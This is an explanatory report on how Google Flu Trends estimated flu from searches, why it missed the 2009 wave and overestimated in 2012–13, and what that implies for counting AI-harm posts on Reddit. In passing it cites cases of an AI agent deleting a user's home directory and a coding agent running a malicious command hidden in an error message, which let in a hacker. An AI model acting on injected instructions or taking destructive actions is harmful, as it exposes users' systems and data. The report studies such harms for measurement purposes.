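# Google Flu Trends as a precedent for tracking AI harms through Reddit posts

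## How illness and harm are counted from what people type

Between 2008 and 2015, Google Flu Trends (GFT) estimated how much flu was going around from the share of web searches related to flu. It missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic and later overestimated flu for two years before Google stopped publishing the figures. Researchers now apply a similar idea to artificial intelligence. They collect posts from Reddit, a site of single-subject forums (subreddits) moderated by volunteers, and count those that describe harm from an AI system. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, ran 5.7 million posts from 2025 and 2026 through an automatic filter and kept 575,000. Researchers hope to learn of trouble before official records show it, as health agencies hoped to do with searches. But as with searches, people may post more about a harm even when it has not become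 more common.

### Why doctors' reports were too slow

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu by counting cases of influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. This is easier than counting all flu infections, about half of which cause no symptoms, according to *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance* (Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues, 2017). A doctor can record ILI without a laboratory test, so the count includes patients who have the same symptoms from another virus.

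The reports come from ILINet, a network of clinics and practices. Each week, about 4,000 of them report their visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) and their total visits, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. In the 2024–25 season, the reports covered more than 124 million visits. CDC weights the state figures by population to calculate the national percentage of visits for ILI, then compares it with a baseline (3.1% in the 2025–26 season) set slightly above the level doctors see when very little flu is circulating.

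Because all this takes time, the published percentage describes the country as it was one to two weeks earlier, and CDC revises it as late reports arrive. That delay is modest for flu in the US, but Priedhorsky and colleagues note that official figures for other diseases and places can lag by months or a whole season. Health agencies had therefore long looked for quicker signs. In *Web Queries as a Source for Syndromic Surveillance*, Hulth, Rydevik and Linde (2009) list those used before web searches: school absences, pharmacy sales, ambulance calls and health complaints at emergency departments. Earlier detection should allow earlier action, though they call this benefit an assumption.

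A nowcast estimates the current level of something before the official figure is out. Health departments can make one from their own incomplete records. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* describes how New York City's health department uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent diagnoses have yet to reach it. Google's nowcast started from web searches rather than health records. The difficulty, as the sociologist Matthew Salganik points out in Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting*, is that some people with flu never search for it, and some people who search for it do not have flu.

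### From searches to posts

Gunther Eysenbach, a health researcher in Toronto, tried to track flu through searches before Google did. Eysenbach had introduced the word "infodemiology" in 2002, at first for the study of what health information people publish online. Google would not share its search data, so for the 2004–05 flu season Eysenbach bought an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms". It asked whether they had the flu and linked to a page of advice, and buying it gave Eysenbach statistics on views and clicks. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach, 2009) reports that clicks rose and fell with flu cases and that searches ran a week ahead of visits to doctors. The study covered only one country and one disease, and a similar attempt with SARS in 2003 had not been sensitive enough to detect the outbreak.

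The field is now mostly called digital epidemiology. Salathé (2018), in *Digital epidemiology*, defines it narrowly as epidemiology that uses data nobody generated for that purpose. Clinics in ILINet fill in a form that CDC designed, whereas search logs and forums exist for other reasons and belong to companies that can change them at will. Mesquita, Perfeito and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological methods in transition*, explain that researchers can therefore seldom prevent biases by design and must correct them afterwards, which works only for the biases they know about.

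Researchers soon used social media more than searches. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Mavragani, 2020) reviewed 338 studies from 2009 to 2018 and found that 45% used Twitter and about 25% used Google, though these shares are rough because most of the studies came from a single publisher. Eysenbach treats searches as demand for information and posts as supply. People search to find something out, but they post to be read, and many people with an embarrassing or boring problem don't want others to read about it.

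### What counts as an AI harm

Flu has measurable symptoms such as fever, but AI harm has no equivalent, so Rowe and colleagues had to write their own case definition. It covers both bad outcomes and worries that stem from the use of AI. One user in their collection found that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had deleted an entire home directory. Others got wrong tax advice from a chatbot, or grieved when a company discontinued their AI companion. The definition excludes complaints about "bots" that mention no AI capability, as well as general complaints about account access. A post about a purely hypothetical harm counts only if the writer clearly expresses anxiety, dread or distress.

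That last rule is defensible, since distress is a harm to the person who feels it. But it makes an AI harm post different from a case of ILI. Counting a healthy person who searches for flu symptoms out of fear is an error, whereas a Reddit user who is terrified that their chats will leak is correctly counted even if no leak has happened. A frightening news story can therefore raise the number of AI harm posts even if the classifier makes no mistakes and no more chats leak.

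### The chain from event to counted post

Between a harm and a number on a chart there are several steps, and at each of them some cases drop out. If each person posts at most once, then

count = N × h × p × c × r + F

where N is the number of users, h the share of them who suffer the harm in a given period, p the share of those who post about it, c the share of those posts that researchers collect, and r the share of collected posts that the classifier recognises. F is the number of flagged posts from people who did not suffer the harm at all.

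In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 users, 0.1%, or 1,000 people, suffer some harm in a month. If 2% of them post about it, and the researchers collect and recognise every post and flag nothing else, the count is 20. The next month, a newspaper runs a story about this kind of harm. Again 1,000 people suffer it, but 4% post, because more of them realise what happened to them or think that others will care. The count doubles to 40, even though the number of people harmed is the same.

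The other 999,000 users read the news as well. Suppose one in 10,000 of them writes a post about it that the classifier accepts. That adds about 100 posts, for a total of 140, seven times the previous month's figure. In this report, the attention effect means posts or searches prompted by news coverage rather than by the writer's own illness or harm. It has long appeared in health data. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, worldwide tweets and searches containing "Ebola" peaked within a day of major news events. Wilson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) conclude from their review, *Social media*, that less newsworthy illnesses are easier to track.

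Priedhorsky and colleagues generalize the formula by treating any observed quantity as the sum of signal, systematic noise and random noise. They call the proportion of the total that comes from noise "deceptiveness". In the example, it is 100 out of 140, or 71%. It can be much higher in real cases. In 2013, readers requested the English Wikipedia article on rabies 1.6 million times, and the US had two cases of the disease.

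The values of c and r depend on the researchers' choices. Rowe and colleagues took posts from 1,000 of more than 100,000 active subreddits, dropped anything under 50 words, and left out comments, so a harm mentioned in a short reply is never counted. Their filter is a language model that follows written instructions. In a hand check of 100 posts, half of them flagged, 70% of the flagged posts were correctly flagged (the filter's precision), and the filter had caught 97% of the posts it should have flagged (its recall, r). That recall figure is too high for the full collection, which holds about nine unflagged posts for every flagged one, whereas the sample held one. At the same rate of misses, recall in the full collection would be nearer 80%.

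Many older studies used simpler tools at this step. Sentiment analysis scores a text as positive, negative or neutral, using a word list or a trained model. A topic model groups texts by shared words or meanings, without predefined categories. Both take few resources to run, but neither is designed to detect whether the writer is a victim. An angry comment on a news story and an angry account of a lost hard drive can get the same sentiment score, and may well be grouped under the same topic.

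### Drift

None of this would matter much for measuring a trend if the shares stayed constant. A monitor that always caught 2% of cases would still show a doubling when cases doubled. But online measures are nearly always being changed by somebody, which can cause drift, a change over time in the relation between a proxy and the thing it stands for. In the "Drifting" section of *Bit by Bit*, Salganik quotes the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan on this problem: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure".

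For a count of posts there are four places where this can happen.

- **Users.** New people arrive and others leave, and they differ in how readily they complain. During the US election of 2012 the share of political tweets that women wrote fluctuated from day to day, so an apparent change of mood could be a change in who was talking. Eysenbach recommends dividing by the total volume of text, which takes care of plain growth but not of a change in the mix.
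- **Vocabulary.** In the Gezi protests in Turkey in 2013, protesters dropped their hashtags once everyone knew what the subject was. Anyone counting hashtags would have seen the protest fade while it was in fact growing.
- **Platform.** A company alters the software or the rules. When a search engine suggests flu queries to people who have started typing, the number of searches per infection goes up.
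- **Classifier.** Researchers rewrite the instructions or replace the model. Rowe and colleagues used one final version for all eighteen months, which keeps this out of their own trend. A monitor that runs for years will probably outlive its model.

Salganik lists three kinds of drift: population, behavioural and system. Changes in the words people use are a form of behavioural drift. Drift in the classifier needs a separate category because the classifier is the researchers' instrument, not part of the site they study.

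Researchers can detect drift by comparing their estimates with a reference series, an independent and regularly updated count of the same thing. GFT had ILINet, whose weekly figures go back to the autumn of 1997, according to CMU Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*. If a clinic had also recorded the 1,000 harmed users in the example each month, the researchers would have seen at once that the jump from 20 posts to 40 came from drift, and they could have re-estimated their model against the new figures (recalibration). Without such a series, they have only the number of posts and too many unknowns to solve for. They can check r by hand and they know roughly what they collect. But they can't determine p unless someone counts h independently, and much of F also stays unknown because a reader often can't tell from a post whether the reported harm happened. For AI harm there are catalogues of incidents,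 which draw heavily on news reports, but nothing like a network of clinics.

A reference series is also an imperfect measure. Before the 2021–22 season, CDC's definition of influenza-like illness (ILI) excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. It no longer does, so ILI figures from before and after the change don't measure quite the same thing.

### Three uses of a monitor

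Whether these problems make a count unusable depends on what the count is for. CDC uses nine data sources to track flu. Each human infection with a novel influenza A virus is notifiable, ILINet tracks the weekly rise and fall of flu-like illness, and a separate network covering about a tenth of the population counts hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu. A Reddit monitor can likewise be used to find a new kind of harm, spot a rise in a known one, or estimate how common a harm is.

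Finding new kinds of harm requires the least accuracy. One of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected describes a coding agent that hit an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which let a hacker into the user's computer. If the post checks out, a security team can learn from it whatever the value of p. False positives take time to read, and drift hardly matters. The danger is that a filter will miss unfamiliar harms, because the people who write it have known ones in mind. In the 2009 pandemic, for example, GFT missed the start despite its vast number of searches, while local news media in Mexico reported the first cases before CDC or the World Health Organization detected them, as Mesquita and colleagues recount.

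To detect a rise, researchers need p, c, r and F to hold steady or change in ways they can measure, but they don't need to know the levels. According to Priedhorsky and colleagues, epidemiologists use ILI this way. They know that it is not the infection rate, and they give more weight to its changes than to its values. Chance is a smaller problem than drift. A monthly count of 20 will vary by four or five either way by chance (the square root of 20 is about 4.5), so a count of 25 is not evidence of a rise. Collecting more posts reduces this problem but does not correct for drift. The jump from 20 to 40 would pass an ordinary significance test. A jump from 20,000 to 40,000 would be more statistically significant, but inferring more harm from it would be just as wrong if drift caused the increase.

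Estimating how common a harm is requires a value for every term. Twenty posts mean 1,000 harmed people if 2% of those harmed post, 4,000 if 0.5% do, and 200 if 10% do. Rowe and colleagues make no such estimate. They describe posts as "noisy traces" and possible early warnings, and note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They also chart the monthly numbers and interpret the growth as a sign of both wider adoption and awareness of AI and more harms that users describe. This interpretation is careful, but it does not separate h from p.

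## How Google Flu Trends was built and how far it missed the official count

GFT's developers fitted their model to ILINet, and critics later checked it against the same series. This let the critics measure the model's errors to a fraction of a percentage point, although not all of their estimates agreed.

### From 50 million queries to 45

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They counted how often people typed each one, by week and by state. Only exact matches counted, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were separate queries. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state that week. This "query fraction" does not rise merely because more people use Google.

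The team fitted its model to CDC's figures for influenza-like illness (ILI) in nine regions of the country, using 128 weeks of data for each region from September 2003 to March 2007. CDC published nothing for the weeks outside the flu season, so the team left those weeks out of the fit. GFT still gave estimates for summer weeks, but nobody had checked them against any data.

The program tested how well each of the 50 million queries, on its own, could estimate flu levels, without starting from a list of flu words. In each region, it fitted a small model to 96 of the 128 weeks, estimated the other 32, and computed the correlation between those estimates and CDC's figures. It did this four times, holding back a different quarter of the weeks each time. Each query's score was the average of its 36 correlations, four from each of nine regions, after a standard transformation that makes correlations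 suitable for averaging. The process fitted 450 million models and used hundreds of machines.

The team decided how many queries to keep by adding up the fractions for larger and larger sets of the best queries and comparing each sum with CDC figures they had held back. The sum for the top 45 matched those figures best, and none of the 45 was plainly unrelated to flu. Eleven concerned complications of flu, eight were about cold and flu remedies, and the rest covered symptoms, antibiotics and related diseases.

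### The equation

The final model has one input and one output:

logit(I(t)) = α logit(Q(t)) + ε

- I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that are for influenza-like illness.
- Q(t) is the share of all searches in week t that match one of the 45 queries.
- α is a single number, the same for every region, that sets how strongly the estimate of visits responds to searches.
- ε is the error, whatever the searches leave unexplained.
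- logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

The logits of 1%, 2% and 4% are −4.60, −3.89 and −3.18, so each doubling of a small percentage adds about 0.7. If α is 1, doubling the share of flu searches nearly doubles the estimated share of visits. Ginsberg and colleagues write the equation with a constant added on the right, which sets the general level of the estimates.

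The model has no term for why people search. An extra search raises Q by the same amount whether it comes from someone with a fever or someone who has just watched the news, and the model uses the same α to convert both into estimated doctor visits until someone refits it.

The old rate worked well at first. Over 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures across the nine regions, and no region fell below 0.92. The team could produce an estimate within about a day, one to two weeks before CDC's report. It also said that two events might make the estimates wrong. The recall of a popular cold remedy would set people searching, and in a pandemic, "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might push the estimates too high.

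### Oscar nominations

Adding queries beyond the 45th made the estimates worse, and performance dropped steeply at the 81st, "oscar nominations". The nominations come out in January, in the middle of flu season, and people all over the country look them up at the same time. Of the queries ranked 46th to 100th, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and they made up more than half of the search volume in that group. Some were about high school basketball, which Americans also play in winter.

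Ginsberg and colleagues report that a program ranked the queries and that they kept the top 45 because that number gave the best fit. The basketball queries ranked lower, so by this account Google's engineers did not weed them out by hand, although critics have said they did. The critics' underlying worry still holds, because if unrelated queries fill a third of the places below the cut, it is partly luck that none ranked above it. A query about illness can also score high because of the season, since people look up bronchitis in winter whether or not the flu is bad that year.

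With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points (nine regions times 128 weeks), some false matches were bound to turn up. The larger problem was that the data points were far from independent. One week resembles the next, the nine regions have winter at the same time, and the whole set covers just four flu seasons. A query therefore had to rise only four times, in roughly the right months, to look like a flu query. If the points had been independent, the best of 50 million series of random noise would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16.

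The team required a good fit in all nine regions, since a random query is less likely to match nine places than one. This guards against local flukes but doesn't exclude searches about the Oscars, which rise in every region in winter. The team also tested the model on a season left out of the fitting. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a later evaluation by Google and CDC staff, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report that the model did about as well on that season as on the seasons it had used. They took this as a sign that it was not over-fitted (matched to the accidents of past data). But the left-out season was also a winter, so the test could not show whether the model was detecting flu or just winter. That would have required data on flu at another time of year.

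GFT was also limited because it was built to predict ILI, not infection with the flu virus. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared five seasons of GFT estimates with laboratory tests. GFT had a correlation of 0.94 with ILI visits but only 0.72 with the share of tests that were positive for flu. ILI visits had a correlation of 0.85 with that share, so GFT's mismatch with the tests came partly from its target and partly from GFT itself. The errors below are all measured against ILI.

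### Spring 2009: the wave it missed

In late April 2009, five months after the launch, the new H1N1 virus ("swine flu") caused an out-of-season outbreak in Queens, New York. In the week ending May 2, doctors in much of the country saw a jump in ILI.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) is the most thorough comparison of GFT with the official record. Olson and colleagues fitted a baseline to ILINet and another to GFT. Each baseline is a smooth yearly curve showing the share of visits expected at that time of year without an epidemic, and anything above it is excess illness. They added up the weekly excess over the whole wave and got 10.3 percentage points in ILINet and 0.3 in GFT, which means GFT caught 3% of the wave.

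In New York City, where the wave was worst, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while GFT's figure for New York peaked at 1.4%. GFT underestimated flu during the 2009 outbreak, although its makers had feared that panic would drive the estimates up. The textbook *Bit by Bit* wrongly states that GFT overestimated it.

Google's engineers later described the same episode more mildly. In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) write that the company updated the model after "slightly underestimating" the 2009 swine flu. The phrase has some merit in percentage points, since ILINet peaked that spring at 2.7% of visits and GFT at 1.5%. When a wave is small and the season is quiet, even a model that misses the wave altogether can't have a large absolute error. But for anyone who wanted to know in May 2009 whether the pandemic was spreading in the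 United States, what mattered was how far visits had risen above their usual level.

Copeland and colleagues also put the largest national error between the launch and the 2012–13 season at 1.13 points, which seems inconsistent with a gap of about 1.2 points at the spring peak. They probably used figures from the revised model, because Google had by then replaced the original estimates with those.

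Cook and colleagues conclude that the original model "performed well" before and during the pandemic as a whole, but concede that it did badly in the first wave, for which they give a correlation with ILINet of 0.29. Olson and colleagues, for almost the same months, give an R² of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for.) The periods differ by a few weeks, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Cook and colleagues left out the weeks of April 27 and May 3 because of the enormous press coverage. ILI shot up then, and the two series appear to move closely together only if those weeks are included. You can't tell from either figure that GFT had missed 97% of the excess.

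### The rebuild

In *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, the economist Doornik (2010) tested the first model and reported that Google's researchers learned of its failure in the summer of 2009. On September 24, Google launched a new version fitted to the old data plus ILINet's figures from the end of March to mid-September.

The original model had about 40 queries by Cook and colleagues' count and the updated one about 160, with only 11 in both. Searches for complications of flu, including the popular misspelling "pnumonia", fell from 42% of the model's search volume to 6%. Specific symptoms such as "fever" rose from 6% to 39%, and general ones such as "early signs of the flu" from 2% to 30%. The word "flu" appeared in 14% of the old queries and 72% of the new.

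GFT mostly tracked searches about the complications of winter flu, and in 2009 people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than ILINet's figures would have suggested. The single query "symptoms of flu" continued to track ILINet throughout the pandemic. The original model included that query, but each query's influence was proportional to its search volume, and the popular ones were about complications.

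The new model gives 94% of the official excess for the spring wave, but Google had fitted it to those very weeks, so the match doesn't count as detection. Google's revised figures also make the record confusing, because a chart drawn from them shows a spring wave that the service did not report at the time. Even with hindsight, the fit was good only for the country as a whole. In New York City, the new model found just 28% of the excess.

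The 2009 model did fairly well in its first real test, the autumn wave. Its estimate peaked at 7.1%, in the same week as the official peak of 7.7%, and it captured 74% of the excess. Google then left the model unchanged. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the company updated its models every year, but Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it had not, because the 2009 model "performed quite well on subsequent years".

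### Winter 2012–13: one failure, three sizes

On January 9, 2013, *Google Flu Trends Says We're Having the Worst Season on Record* (Oremus, 2013) pointed out in Slate that CDC was calling the same season "moderately severe". The next month, *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013) reported in Nature that GFT had drastically overestimated the peak.

The size of GFT's overestimate depends on the source. Olson and colleagues compare GFT's peak of 10.6% with an official peak of 6.1%, a ratio of 1.7. Copeland and colleagues compare 10.56% with 4.52%, a ratio of 2.3. Olson and colleagues also give a ratio of 2.68. All three ratios describe the same winter, and the weekly numbers that Copeland and colleagues published show why they differ.

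| Week starting | ILINet | GFT | GFT divided by ILINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.3 |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.9 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.3 |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.3 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.2 |

The comparison of peaks uses two different weeks, three weeks apart, because ILINet peaked just before the new year and GFT peaked in mid-January. The error is larger, 6.04 points, when both series are compared in the week of January 13, because ILINet had fallen by then and GFT had not.

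The ratio of 2.68 compares excess illness over the whole season, 73.2 points in GFT against 27.3 in ILINet. Subtracting a baseline from both series makes the ratio larger. With a baseline of 2%, for example, the two peaks are 8.6 and 4.1 points above it, and their ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.1. The sum also includes the many weeks in which GFT was above its baseline and ILINet was not.

*Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013), a chart made during the season, gives a fourth figure, a gap of 6.3 points for the week of January 13. CDC's later revisions probably account for the difference from 6.04.

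A hospital planning for the worst week would have cared most about the comparison of peaks. But GFT got the direction wrong as well as the level. Between the weeks of December 23 and January 13, it rose by a third while the official figure fell by a quarter, so someone who checked it in mid-January would have wrongly concluded that the flu was getting worse.

GFT had been overestimating flu since well before that winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that it was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011, to September 1, 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65% above CDC's figure. Few people noticed, because there was little flu and the absolute gap was small. Copeland and colleagues put GFT's estimate at 2.86% and CDC's at 1.74%. Accounts differ on whether news coverage or changes to Google's own search page caused the long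 overestimate, and an update in 2013 reduced it but did not eliminate it.

### High correlation, wrong level

GFT's estimates stayed highly correlated with ILINet even when they were inaccurate. For the 2012–13 season alone, Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.90 between the two, about as high as in the years when GFT was accurate.

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together along a straight line, regardless of the line's height or steepness, so estimates can correlate perfectly with the true values and still be wrong. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 for true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is 10 too low. It would also have been 1 if GFT had reported exactly double the official figure every week.

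Olson and colleagues therefore also looked at the slope, which is how many points GFT rises for each point in the official count. A sound monitor has a slope near 1. In spring 2009 the original model's slope in New York City was 0.05, so it missed nearly the whole wave. In 2012–13 the slope was 1.91 nationally and 2.63 in New York City, where GFT reported more than two and a half times the true excess. Yet the national R², the statistic on which Google had mainly relied, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.91 for the spring 2009 wave and 0.90 for the 2012–13 season.

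The model's errors show up more clearly when several years are pooled. Across all the weeks in which the updated model ran live, R² was 0.73, down from 0.94 in the period Google had fitted it to. Within a single season the slope stays roughly constant, but it changes between seasons, so weeks from different years don't lie on one line. A good fit within one year is therefore weak evidence that comparisons between years are reliable. The same problem applies to counts of AI harm posts. A Reddit count could closely follow an independent record from month to month in 2025, and again in 2026, yet still have doubled between the two years because people had become twice as likely to post.

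### An inflated level that looked like early warning

Copeland and colleagues write that the magnitude of flu was generally a secondary concern and that they judged accuracy mainly by the start and peak of the season. That is reasonable for a warning system, and it would excuse a lot of overestimation if GFT had got the timing right.

GFT showed the 2011–12 and 2012–13 flu epidemics starting eight weeks earlier than ILINet did for the country as a whole. Olson and colleagues date the start of an epidemic to the first of several consecutive weeks above a threshold, set at the upper 95% limit of the baseline. In the 2011–12 season, GFT crossed its threshold at the end of December and ILINet crossed its own in late February. In 2012–13, GFT crossed in late September and ILINet in late November. In New York City, GFT was eleven weeks early that season.

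It is doubtful that GFT really detected the 2012–13 flu season two months ahead. At the time, its early alarm could have looked like a success, because the case for using searches was that people search before they see a doctor. But a two-month lead would require some sick people to search in September for an illness that took them to a doctor in November. The record gives stronger reasons for doubt. A real lead should move the whole curve forward, and GFT's peak that season came three weeks after ILINet's. GFT also didn't usually run early. It crossed its threshold a week late in the 2010–11 season, and in the national figures for the seasons before the pandemic, the updated model was never early.

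Inflation alone can produce the effect. Suppose the true share of visits is 1.2% one week in autumn and rises by a tenth of a point a week, so that it reaches a threshold of 2% after eight weeks. A monitor that reads 60% too high, as GFT did at the start of 2012, starts at 1.92% and passes the threshold after one week, seven weeks early, only because its readings are inflated. A mild season with no epidemic would also trigger it, since the reading passes 2% once the true share reaches 1.3%. Olson and colleagues gave each series its own threshold, computed from its own values, which corrects for a monitor that has always read too high but not for one that has recently begun to.

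An alarm that comes before the official one is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a monitor works well. Health officials who used GFT to time vaccine distribution, one of the uses Copeland and colleagues mention, would have needed a way to tell whether its estimates were early or just too high. The timing of the peak is one such check, but it comes too late to help with the decision.

### Old official figures did better

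GFT's main appeal was its speed, so the natural comparison is with estimates based on the official figures already available. Flu levels change fairly slowly, so an old figure is a decent estimate of the current level.

Doornik ran this test early. His simplest model uses only past ILINet values, and its forecasts two weeks ahead missed by an average of 14% between October 2008 and June 2009, while GFT missed by 30%. Neither predicted the jump in April, but the forecasts from Doornik's models recovered within two weeks, once the new figures arrived, while GFT could not incorporate them.

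Lazer and colleagues did the same for the updated model, over weeks that they had not used for fitting. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss in percentage points, counting overestimates and underestimates alike:

- GFT alone: 0.486
- official figures two to four weeks old, adjusted for the week of the year: 0.311
- both together: 0.232

"The Parable of Google Flu" also reported that public CDC data, even when three weeks old, predicted current flu levels better than GFT did.

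Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even cruder rule, which used the previous week's official percentage as the estimate for each week. Over GFT's whole run, from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had a mean absolute error of 0.20, compared with 0.38 for GFT.

Judging GFT against CDC's final figures is arguably unfair, because officials at the time had only incomplete figures, which CDC revised for weeks. Kandula and Shaman (2019) make this point in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* and argue that GFT's reputation is worse than it deserves. The gap does narrow when GFT is compared with a forecast from the incomplete official figures. For one-week-ahead estimates, leaving out 2012–13, they report an average squared error of 0.382 for GFT and 0.301 for that forecast. In 2012–13, the errors were 5.753 and 0.431, though squaring gives extra weight to large misses.

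But the objection does not reverse the result. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with the unrevised figures and got errors of 0.27 for last week's number and 0.42 for GFT. *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* (Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, 2014) also used unrevised data, and its model based on official figures had a smaller error than its model based on GFT in each of the three seasons from 2011 to 2014.

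The searches did hold some information that ILINet's past figures did not, since combining GFT with old official figures beat using either alone in Lazer and colleagues' comparison. But their combined model corrected each week's estimate using GFT's errors from two and three weeks earlier. Without ILINet, there would have been no way to measure those errors and no official figure from the previous week to fall back on.

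## Why it overestimated: what re-fitted models showed

In early 2013, GFT's estimates were more than double the official figure. Google's engineers blamed news coverage, while Lazer and colleagues suspected changes Google had made to its own search page. Neither group had direct proof, but later researchers showed that a model re-fitted every week would have avoided most of the error, whichever explanation was right.

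### A scare that lasted all winter

Copeland and colleagues hypothesized that news coverage inflated the estimates because people who read about a bad flu season became worried and looked up flu. Google had seen this effect on a small scale in 2008, when The New York Times reported on the launch and printed one of the queries in the model. Searches for that query rose immediately.

GFT had "spike detectors" to guard against such jumps. They compared each query's latest count with the range expected from past variation and removed sharp rises. Google built them to catch surges lasting three to seven days, because it knew that most surges caused by news lasted that long. In 2012–13, several flu queries stayed unusually high for the whole season, and the detectors let them through. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes a Google engineer as saying that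 the company saw more flu-related searches in the United States in early 2013 than ever before.

The number of searches doesn't show why people made them. To support its explanation that news coverage was the cause, Google published a chart comparing the volume of flu news with GFT's error. Lazer and colleagues point out that the chart is labeled 2004 to 2013, but its news line seems to begin only in 2010. It therefore leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009. In the years it does cover, the coverage and the error were both large in only one winter. Google did not release its news figures or explain where they came from.

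The evidence that searches follow the news in general is firmer. *Learning from pandemics* (2021) found that US searches for "flu" during the 2009 pandemic had a correlation of 0.85 with news mentions and only 0.27 with cases. For searches for "Covid-19" in Spain in 2020, the correlations were 0.44 and −0.03. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* (2026) found that news coverage of hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and remdesivir predicted later searches much more strongly than searches predicted later coverage. These results make Google's hypothesis plausible, but they don't measure how many of the extra searches in January 2013 came from people who had read the news.

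### Errors that began before the headlines

Lazer and colleagues' main objection is that the 2013 news coverage Google blamed can't have caused errors in 2011. GFT had been too high in most weeks since August 2011, and it was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012. Google's chart makes this hard to see because it shows the error in percentage points, and the gap in points was small that winter. Copeland and colleagues don't answer this objection.

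GFT had come through earlier flu scares, including those missing from the chart, without large overestimates, but this is a less convincing objection. Google had fitted the model that failed in 2012–13 to data that included the bird flu scare and the first wave of swine flu, so its good match there proves little. The autumn wave of 2009 was a live test, but *Learning from pandemics* reports that news mentions and searches for "flu" had already dropped a long way by the time cases peaked in October and November. The 2009 model had probably never been used live during a long scare, and it was more vulnerable to one than the original model because far more of its queries contained the word "flu".

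### Changes to the search page

Lazer and colleagues' own explanation is that Google changed its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that its results now suggested additional searches, and in February 2012 that they now listed possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Either change could have increased flu searches when no more people were ill, and GFT would have counted the extra searches as extra patients. For example, someone who looked up the flu might click on a suggested search for flu treatments, and someone who typed "fever" might see flu listed as a possible cause and then look up how to tell it from a cold.

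The critics could not check this directly because Google kept the list of queries secret. Instead, they used Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose volume rises and falls with a given series of numbers. Searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between flu and a cold, closely followed GFT's errors. Those are the searches the two changes would have encouraged.

This is better evidence than a coincidence of dates, but it is still circumstantial. Worried or mildly ill people would make the same searches after reading the news. Google also changed its search engine so often (its official search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone) that a critic could find a change shortly before almost any error. The June 2011 date fits well, since the long run of overestimates began that August, but the diagnoses of February 2012 came too late to explain the error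 in January 2012. A direct test would compare people who saw the suggestions with people who did not. Only Google could have run that test, and Copeland and colleagues do not report one.

Both causes may have contributed, and they could have reinforced each other. Google based its suggestions largely on what other people had searched for, so searches prompted by a news scare would have influenced them. If the 65% inflation of January 2012 had simply continued, an official figure of 4.52% in the week of January 13, 2013, would have produced an estimate of about 7.4%. GFT's estimate was 10.56%. By this rough calculation, about half of the error was an older problem and the other half was new that winter. One week's ratio is weak evidence for such a split, but Google's own figures also support it.

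### Google's table as an experiment

Copeland and colleagues' paper ends with a table of what other models would have estimated for five weeks of the bad winter. One is the live model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012. Comparing its estimates with the live model's shows how much of the error came from old training data.

Two others, Lasso and ElasticNet, also change the method. In the live model, a popular query counted for more than a rare one, even if the rare one tracked flu better. The obvious remedy is to give each query its own weight, β. But with many queries and only a few hundred weeks of data, ordinary regression will find weights that match the past by accident. Lasso and elastic net discourage this by adding a penalty for large weights. Elastic net chooses the weights that minimize

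sum of squared errors + λ₁ × (sum of |β|) + λ₂ × (sum of β²)

The λ₁ penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful queries to exactly zero. The λ₂ penalty shrinks large weights and tends to spread them over queries that rise and fall together. Lasso has only the λ₁ penalty. The last column of Google's table is headed "BSTS", probably short for Bayesian structural time series, a method that models trends and seasonal patterns explicitly.

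The errors below are each model's estimate minus CDC's figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Week of December 23 | Week of January 13 | Average size over five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live GFT | +1.83 | +6.04 | 4.56 |
| Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 | +0.10 | +3.69 | 2.41 |
| Lasso | +0.67 | +2.36 | 1.87 |
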